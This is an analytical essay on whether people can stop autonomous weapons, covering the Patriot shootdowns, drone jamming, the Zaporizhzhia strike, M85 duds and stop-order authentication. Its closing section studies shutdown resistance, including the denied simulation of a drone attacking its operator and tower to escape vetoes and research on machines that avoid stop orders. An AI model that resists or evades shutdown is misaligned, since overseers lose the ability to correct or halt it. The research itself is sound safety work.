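Roboticists use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University helped develop it in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person must spend on it before turning to another:

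fan-out ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a patrol drone can manage alone for 120 seconds and each check takes 20, one operator can supervise seven drones (120 ÷ 20 + 1). Checking all seven takes 140 seconds, so each drone is alone for 120 seconds between checks. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator never tires and that two drones never need help at once. Mary Cummings and others later included the time machines spend waiting for the operator's attention, which lowers the number.

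The formula describes routine work and can mislead in an emergency. Suppose a software fault makes each of seven drones attack a wrong target every 10 seconds, and the operator must stop them one at a time, taking 20 seconds for each. The first drone makes two attacks before it stops, the last makes 14, and all seven make 56 in total. A single command that stopped all seven after 20 seconds would have limited the total to 14.

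Greater autonomy increases fan-out because the operator can leave each machine alone for longer. If the neglect time doubled to 240 seconds, the operator could supervise 13 drones, but each would go unwatched for four minutes at a time. An army short of soldiers would welcome this, but faults would take longer to notice, and more machines would be attacking in the meantime.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

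The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March when a Patriot crew saw it on their radar. The software had labelled it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They approved the launch, and the Patriot missile killed both men on the Tornado.

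If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen had no warning of it.

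*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators concluded the crew had followed the rules. The crew had a minute to decide and a person approved the shot, which would satisfy many proposals for human control. They needed better information, or a reason to doubt what the screen showed, more than the power to refuse.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left Patriot systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could double-check targets before firing. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused them to fire. A missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

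*Patriot Wars* (John Hawley, 2017) describes a dispute over whether the officer still had time to act after the launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, because it thought he had enough evidence to realise the mistake. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, thought the board was judging with hindsight. White's father also declined to blame the operators, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

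Hawley's criticism of the design is more persuasive than the board's criticism of the officer. Patriot's automatic mode used engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The mode was mostly either on or off, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement. The standby order added a human check, which the officer removed without realising it.

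The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also counted about 41,000 allied flights in the Iraq war, but only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. An operator who approved every alarm would have been right most of the time but would still have fired at about four allied aircraft.

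The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine intercepts successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine incoming missiles caused casualties or damage. But it recommended more operator involvement, because the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than the crowded skies over Iraq.

Scharre credits the crews with preventing something worse, because they could regain control after each mistake. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept misidentifying aircraft. But the same cases weaken his claim that differences between people protect against mass failure. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the same software, so another crew might well have also approved the shot at the Tornado.

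### A gun in South Africa and a cruiser in the Red Sea

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 14 during an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground. The gun swung towards the neighbouring guns and fired along the line. The press at first suspected the gun's computer, but South African media later reported that the military's inquiry had blamed a mechanical failure. The case is therefore poor evidence about software choosing the wrong target, though writers on autonomous weapons often cite it.

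The incident is better evidence about how much time people have to step in. Some early accounts describe an officer running to shut the gun down while it kept firing. Later ones describe a single burst of 15 to 20 shells. This type of gun has two barrels that each fire about 550 rounds a minute, so such a burst lasts about one second. If the later accounts are right, nobody could have intervened once it began. Better maintenance, a safer place to stand, or a solid metal stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people could have saved the victims.

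Delays also occur when people make the decisions. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." An officer responsible for the engagement gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

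The crew were under pressure. The carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The network that shared aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Navy officials still considered the incident preventable, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports.

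An automatic system firing two missiles a minute for five minutes would have launched about ten. The cruiser launched two and targeted a third jet without firing at it. Human involvement did not prevent the mistake, but it may have kept more aircraft from being lost during the delay.

### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Hawley recalls that after the Patriot shootdowns, an American general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Freedburg (2017) blamed similar problems for deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets, saying that operators could not switch quickly enough from monitoring a machine to directing it.

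Automation bias can cause mistakes even when people are alert. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either a human analyst or an AI system, and varied how thoroughly tested that source appeared to be.

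People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course that explains what a machine can do but not how it fails might therefore make operators trust the machine too much.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed a large, international sample of the public. The respondents were not tired or under fire, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment is useful evidence about who relies on AI too much, but it doesn't measure how often a trained crew would approve a mistaken attack.

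Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments with more than 500 participants in total, people briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot responded to about 50% afterward.

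The images disappeared quickly, which left participants unsure and probably made them more willing to defer. An operator with clear, continuous video might stick to their own judgment more often. But an operator with a few seconds and a poor picture is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw only a symbol on a radar screen.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task. These results are a reason not to assume that a human supervisor always makes a weapon safer. However, the review measured average performance, and a supervisor who slightly lowers a weapon's everyday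 accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent one catastrophic run of attacks.

### Can people decide beforehand?

Supporters of autonomous defences reply that people can make some decisions before an attack, by choosing what the machine may fire at and setting limits on area, time and number of attacks. The captain of the ship facing the faster missile has only 33 seconds after it appears, but may have had hours to study the shipping lanes and airline routes before switching on the automatic mode.

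Setting the firing rules in advance works well when the attack is close to what people planned for and the machine can detect what matters. Far out at sea, an object skimming the waves at 900 metres per second is almost certainly a missile, because no airliner flies like that. If the gun is set to fire only at such objects, it already checks most of what a careful officer would want to know, so having the officer look at each one would add little.

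The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software is set in advance to mark out a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft it is tracking, which it can do more reliably than a person. Scharre reports that an operator still checks and approves each target before the system fires. The zone protects only aircraft that the radar has identified correctly, so the operator's check is a second chance to catch an error.

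Deciding beforehand is much less reliable when the scene can change in ways the machine cannot detect. An armoured vehicle that starts carrying wounded prisoners still matches a drone's stored description of a target.

Advance decisions can also be wrong from the start. The people who chose the criteria that made Patriot label the Tornado as a missile were under no time pressure. They based the criteria on many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, but the British board of inquiry thought much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better. The crew had only a minute to question a decision that others had made long before.

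After a sudden crash in 2010, American regulators introduced rules that automatically pause stock trading when a price falls too fast, so nobody has to notice the problem first. A trading pause applies to everyone, but a ship that pauses its guns cannot make the enemy pause too. Similar limits would suit a drone searching for targets better than a gun protecting a crew, because the drone might only miss a target if it paused needlessly.

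Whoever sets the limits also has to revise them as conditions change. Patriot's automatic procedures might have suited a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few allied aircraft. In Iraq, allied flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and commanders could have known this from their flight schedules. Commanders had days to change the settings, while the crew that saw the Tornado had one minute.

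## Does a stop order reach the machine, and do self-destruct devices work?

Armies often add autonomy to a drone because the enemy keeps cutting its radio link. A stop order would have to travel over that same link, so the drone is most likely to be acting alone when the order can't reach it. An army can try to keep the pilot connected or build in a device that makes the drone harmless without an order. The war in Ukraine has tested the links, and some of the best field evidence on self-destruct devices comes from Lebanon in 2006.

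### From target lock to impact

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the noise reaches the drone about 100 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 500 metres, the noise is about 400 times as strong. Better antennas and coding can overcome some of the interference, but pilots still often lose contact shortly before impact.

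Terminal guidance takes over for that last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick, and a computer on the drone kept steering it towards the moving car. The drone carried no explosive.

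In combat, the pilot may lose contact soon after the lock. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a Ukrainian deputy minister, told the defence publication Janes that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, which is also the range at which Russian jammers tend to work. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1,000 metres in 36 seconds. If the pilot locks on at that distance and jamming cuts the link at 600 metres, the pilot has about 14 seconds to call off the attack, and nobody can recall the drone for the remaining 22 seconds or so. A pilot who needs four seconds to notice a problem and act cannot respond to a child who appears more than 10 seconds after the lock.

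The pilot can no longer recall the drone once the link fails, which may be some time after handing over the steering. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet attack drone communicates through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but a steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellites, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

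A drone that flies without a link cannot be recalled after launch. Analysts who examined crashed examples of Russia's V2U concluded that it could fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and strike without human intervention, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. That is long enough to travel 60 kilometres, and far longer than the 22 seconds in the earlier example.

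### How common these drones are

Terminal guidance is now routine on both sides, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Trench Art, a military affairs newsletter, reports that large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range Ukrainian drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing ones. The news report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* counts dozens of such systems in Ukraine, some installed in thousands of drones. In the same report, people in the industry admitted that the software often still needs improvement.

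Official and commercial figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. The Hindustan Times account of the announcement gives no starting figure, and a count of successes doesn't show how often the software failed or hit the wrong thing. The Fourth Law advertises that drones with its add-on module, the TFL-1, hit their targets two to five times as often and cost 10% to 20% more. If the least favourable of those figures are right, each hit costs 40% less (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6), which would explain why armies want the module.

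The ministry says a human decides whether to use the technology. El HuffPost reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system deployed so far keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. The Fourth Law's head of testing made the same point to NPR when asked about safeguards. But choosing the right target at the start does not protect against anything that goes wrong after the link drops.

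Humans may not choose every target, even on the Ukrainian side. A specialist interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* saw AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of Ukrainian drones hitting Russian supply vehicles at long range. But video is weak evidence of who chose the target, because a drone following a pilot's selection can look the same.

Evidence of Russian drones that choose their own targets is growing, but much of it comes from Ukrainian officials. Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, claimed in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniya drones a day around Zaporizhzhia (UA.NEWS's *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, also described Russia using AI-equipped Molniya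 drones against the city. He added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Neither man gave an error rate in those accounts.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old accounting student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Hindustan Times summarises the findings of a New York Times investigation into the attack.

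The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer, a type sold to the public from $249, inside two of them. Its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified its targets. The software had most likely picked out the station's propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

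Ukrainian officials supplied much of this account, and Ukraine is a party to the war, but the code and the missing antennas are unusually good physical evidence. The summaries differ on how much the operators decided. Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target, while The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that they directed it to that station and it selected a target only at the end. In both accounts, the machine chose an object from a class, which would make it autonomous under the Geneva experts' characterisation.

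The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around an apartment building near the station, so it apparently didn't mistake the building for a propane tank. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building or turned away on seeing people there. Neither was possible once the link failed, and the drone flew without it for at least eight minutes, assuming a speed of 100 km/h.

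### What happened in Libya

Many writers place the first autonomous attack in Libya in March 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government were driving back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers and their supply convoys. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

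This does not show that a Kargu-2 chose and killed anyone by itself. The panel's sentence about hunting down soldiers lists it alongside larger uncrewed aircraft "and other loitering munitions", so it doesn't attribute a particular attack to the Kargu-2. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, according to an article reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Although it was programmed to work without a link, its operators may not have used that capability that day.

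It is also uncertain whether the autonomous weapons killed anyone. The panel reported that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties from the drones as a group. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) inferred from this that the autonomous weapons had probably killed people, whereas Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel had not specified whether anyone died. To settle the question, investigators would need something like the code from Zaporizhzhia or the drone's record of a particular flight.

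### Keeping the pilot connected

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone as pulses of light, so radio jamming has no effect. These drones solve the recall problem better than anything else in use, because the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the final moments. Russia was the first to use them on a large scale.

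However, the drone has to carry a spool of cable, which takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or a larger battery. It can fly no farther than the cable's length, and the cable may snag on a tree or snap in a sharp turn. If the cable breaks, the drone loses contact with its pilot, just as it would if its radio were jammed, and needs preset instructions for what to do next. A fibre-optic drone also occupies one pilot for the whole flight, so it doesn't help an army that wants each soldier to control several.

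Radio links can resist jamming by hopping rapidly between frequencies or by using antennas that receive mainly from one direction. In a mesh network, nearby drones relay one another's signals, so a drone can stay in contact with the pilot even when it can't receive the pilot's signal directly. Russia began using mesh networks in 2025. But some drones have to serve as relays, and shooting down enough of them cuts the connection. Every transmission can also help the enemy find the sender.

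Satellite links avoid some of these problems. An analyst told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink was "almost impossible to jam", though a link that is hard to jam can still fail in a dive, as the Hornet shows. Using satellite links also makes an army dependent on whoever runs the satellites. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation, and Russia then relied more heavily on its mesh networks. An army that sent stop orders through such a service could lose the ability to recall its drones because of a company's business or political decision.

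### Breaking off when the link drops

A designer can avoid depending on the link by making the drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact, which is mostly a matter of software. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, Karmin, of the drone maker KrattWorks, says that when one of the company's drones loses satellite navigation, it can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it recovers the signal. An attack drone could follow a similar rule when it loses contact with its pilot.

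The more often jamming succeeds, the more hits an army loses by making its drones always break off when they lose their link. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them after the pilots have locked on. If all 60 break off, the jammers have protected 60 targets. If the drones carry on and terminal guidance succeeds 70% of the time, 42 of them hit. RSIS (2026), an international affairs school in Singapore, reports that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukraine's AI-guided drones by the middle of 2026. If those drones always broke off when they lost their link, jamming would again protect Russian targets.

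The benefit to bystanders depends on where the drones are flying. If a civilian comes too close after the link fails in one attack out of 200, the 42 hits per 100 drones will harm civilians about once for every 500 drones launched. On a busy street, it might happen in one attack out of 10, or about four times for every 100 drones. All these numbers are invented, but they show why an army might reasonably let a drone continue its attack on a tank in a field but have it break off an attack on a car in a town. Crews could set the rule before each launch.

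A less restrictive rule would let a drone finish an attack on a target its pilot had already selected but forbid it to look for another. The Pentagon applies this rule to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The rule keeps most of the benefit of terminal guidance and would have ruled out the attack on Zaporizhzhia. It would hamper long-range attacks against moving targets, where a pilot may lose contact before seeing anything to select. A specialist quoted in UNN's article on AI and jamming expected operators to handle such attacks by guiding a drone to the right area and letting it search from there. He also warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

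### Forged and stolen stop orders

An enemy who can forge a convincing stop order can disable a drone without shooting it down. A command that reaches every drone at once is the most useful kind in an emergency, as Knight Capital's losses illustrate, but it is also the most valuable to steal. An air-defence crew would be defenceless during an attack if its guns accepted a false shutdown order.

Authentication is the standard protection. The operator's station and the drone share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from the order and a number that increases with each order, then transmits all three. The drone does the same calculation and obeys only if its result matches the code and the number is higher than the last one it accepted. An enemy without the key can't produce the right code, and replaying an old order fails because its number is out of date.

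The code has to be long enough to resist guessing. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. If an enemy tried 100 different codes a second for an hour, the chance of guessing the right one would be about 1 in 12,000. A 64-bit code would make a correct guess practically impossible and add only four bytes to the message.

Captured drones are a more serious weakness. The Ukrainian specialists who opened the computer from Zaporizhzhia could read everything on it. If a drone like that had stored a secret key shared by the whole fleet, they might have copied the key and sent stop orders to the rest. Designers can give each drone its own key so that one capture exposes only one drone, but then a single message can't stop them all. Digital signatures avoid this trade-off because the station signs orders with a private key and each drone carries only a public key, which can check signatures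 but not create them. Someone who steals the station's private key, or bribes the person using it, can still sign any order.

Authentication also can't get a message through jamming. Repeating the order helps if the interference is patchy. If each message has an independent 10% chance of arriving, ten messages give a 65% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9^10). Under steady jamming, all ten are likely to fail together. The drone's confirmation has to travel back over the same bad link, so if no reply comes, the operator can't tell whether the drone stopped, crashed or carried on. Even with authentication, designers still have to choose between a drone that jamming can disarm and one that stays dangerous when jammed.

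### What the M85 did in Lebanon

When a stop order can't reach a machine, any remaining safeguard has to be built into the machine itself. The self-destruct device on the M85, an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, proved much less reliable than claimed. Each shell holds 49 bomblets, each with a fuze that should set it off on impact. If the fuze fails, a slow-burning charge that starts as the bomblet arms itself in the air should detonate it after about 15 seconds. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s would fail to explode, and British commanders who used them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

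Israel fired shells carrying M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. *M85*, a study for Norwegian People's Aid (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), calculates how many shells opened normally at three sites and how many duds, or unexploded bomblets, they left. Norway's army had tested the same type of bomblet in 2006.

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
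| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Across the three Lebanese sites, 42 of the 392 bomblets were duds, or nearly 11%. At the rate in the Norwegian tests, about four would have been duds.

The researchers could study only reported sites, and people reported sites because they found unexploded bomblets there. A shell whose 49 bomblets all exploded would have left nothing to report, so the true average was probably lower than 11%. Chris Clark, who managed the United Nations mine-action programme in southern Lebanon, put it at 6% or more, according to *Lebanon: What a 'Safe' Cluster Bomb Did*. But the researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left another 43 duds, and counting them would have raised that site's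 failure rate to 25%. Even 6% is more than five times the Norwegian result.

Conditions in Lebanon were fairly good for the bomblets. Most of the ground was hard, the ammunition was well kept, and the Israeli gunners were not under artillery fire. The researchers expected worse results with older stocks or on soft ground, which cushions the impact.

### Why the tests missed it

The Norwegian range's hard gravel surface was ideal for an impact fuze. Almost every bomblet that armed exploded when it landed, so the self-destruct device had to act in only 35 cases out of 9,408. It failed in nine of those cases, about one in four. The bomblet therefore appeared highly reliable, but the tests provided very little information about the self-destruct device. Without the device, the bomblets' failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

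The backup could also fail along with the main fuze, because both depended on the bomblet arming correctly in the air and both fired the same detonator. A knock from another bomblet as they left the shell could jam the arming slide and disable both. About half the duds that the researchers found in Lebanon from shells that had opened normally had never fully armed, so the self-destruct device could not work. In the other half, both systems had failed. The 1996 limits for scattered mines require a backup that still works when the self-destruct mechanism fails, and the M85 shows how hard that can be to build.

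M85s left fewer duds than the older American bomblets Israel also used, which had no self-destruct device. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the device and how much from newer ammunition and better manufacturing. Israel fired an estimated four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds, as Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* points out. In April 2007, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden.

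Duds that never armed can also explode. According to Norwegian People's Aid, 19.4% of the unarmed M85 duds from the Norwegian trials exploded when testers put them in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling. So when a self-destruct device fails and leaves an unarmed dud, a child or farmer may still be able to set it off.

### From bomblets to drones

The 10% figure should not be applied to drones. A gun subjects an M85 to violent acceleration and spin, and the shell ejects it among 48 others. An attack drone takes off gently, can check its own circuits in flight and may report a fault while the link still works. It is also large enough to carry a self-destruct device with its own battery and detonator. No one appears to have published a comparable field count for attack drones, so their devices could be much more reliable than the M85's or, if makers build them cheaply and in a hurry, no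 better.

The reasons for the M85's failures are more relevant than the failure rate. If a drone's self-destruct timer runs off the main battery, a hit that cuts the power will stop the timer and leave the warhead live. If the timer and the attack software run on the same computer, a crash could freeze both. Testers should damage the main system on purpose and count only the cases in which the backup had to work. To be 95% confident that a backup fails no more than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 such cases without a failure, or about 3,000 for a limit of one in 1,000. The Norwegian trial, which was large for its time, had 35 such cases.

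A self-destruct device can stop a lost drone from searching for hours and prevent a live warhead from being left in a field, but even a perfect one would do little about a mistaken attack already under way. The drone in Zaporizhzhia exploded when it hit a wall, probably well before any timer would have run out, and blowing it up a few seconds earlier might have killed the same people.

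## Could a machine have reasons to resist being stopped?

A stop order can fail because a fuze sticks or an antenna breaks. Some AI researchers also worry that a machine's software could avoid an order that would otherwise get through, because stopping would keep the machine from reaching its goal. A better antenna might not prevent this, since the software could steer the machine out of radio range.

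The known weapon accidents are of the first kind, broadly understood, because the order to stop came late, was never given or could not reach the weapon. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the crew of the USS Gettysburg misjudged what they were shooting at or what their own orders would do. The gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007 apparently had a mechanical fault, and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for communicating with an operator. No investigator appears to have found a weapon evading an order so that it could finish its mission. The accidents were still serious, and Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

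Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design a machine that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proves three theorems suggesting that machines that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they lose something by doing so.

Many machines pose no risk of resisting shutdown. *The shutdown problem* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly has no information about the possibility of a shutdown and no way to prevent one, so its goals don't affect whether people can stop it. The problem arises when a machine has a goal, has information about its own off switch and can interfere with that switch.

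*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against a machine causing its own shutdown, because people might want the machine to encourage a shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. For example, a drone that detects a fault in its target recognition should arguably ask its operator to switch it off.

### The drone said to have killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated test that had gone badly wrong. The story spread after it appeared in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

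In PolitiFact's account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final instruction. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, and when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. After more training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

None of this had happened. On 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that it had run any such simulation, Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports.

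The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Suppose the software gets 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying. If the operator vetoes three attacks out of ten, an obedient drone scores 70, while one that prevents the vetoes scores 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, a drone that does so scores only 50, and obedience is the better choice again. But each penalty covers only a method that somebody thought of, so destroying the tower still scores 100.

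Destroying the tower helps the drone only because the operator has a veto, and the drone attacks if it receives no message. If it needed approval for each shot, cutting the link would leave it with no points, which would remove that particular incentive.

### The off-switch game

A machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the machine is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents a simple model of when a machine gains by leaving its off switch alone.

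In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone and deferring to a well-informed person, who would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0).

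A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting. It also gets 10 by deferring to a person who never errs, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9 on average.

| | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure robot | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
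| Robot certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The unsure robot does best by deferring to the person until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. Above that rate, it does better to switch itself off. If the person makes any errors at all, the certain robot does better to act alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly never lowers the robot's expected score, and raises it whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But they did not think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

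### A fixed order to destroy a target

Suppose a commander sends a machine to destroy a radar, and its software scores plans only by whether the radar ends up destroyed. Refugees then stop beside the radar, and the commander sends a stop order. The unsure robot would treat that order as evidence that the attack had become a mistake. This machine can't use that evidence, because its score doesn't depend on refugees. Obeying would only lower its chance of destroying the radar, so if it can avoid the order, doing so is the better plan by its score.

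An obvious remedy is to make the software obey automatically, without weighing whether it should. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined this with a machine that has a 10% chance of a programming error in its goal. In half of the faulty cases, the machine ignores every instruction and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 (0.05 × 50). The person using it can gain at most 2, so the machine isn't worth using. If programmers hard-code it to shut down on command, the person can gain 0.9 on average.

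A stop command is useless if the machine can avoid the conditions the command needs to work. For example, a drone can receive a stop order only where there is a signal, and a route planner with a faulty goal might choose a route through a valley without one.

Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. In Carey's model, a machine given a large reward for shutting down will shut down even when it is working properly. If the designers set the reward equal to what the machine would have earned by carrying on, it will avoid the off switch for even a trivial advantage.

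Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses making shutdown the machine's main goal. A weak machine that can't switch itself off would do useful work in return for being shut down, and a dangerously capable one would shut itself down. Conitzer points out that the capable machine might do great damage while doing so, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. The idea seems particularly unsuitable for an armed drone, which might reach its goal by getting itself shot down.

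### Objections to the off-switch game

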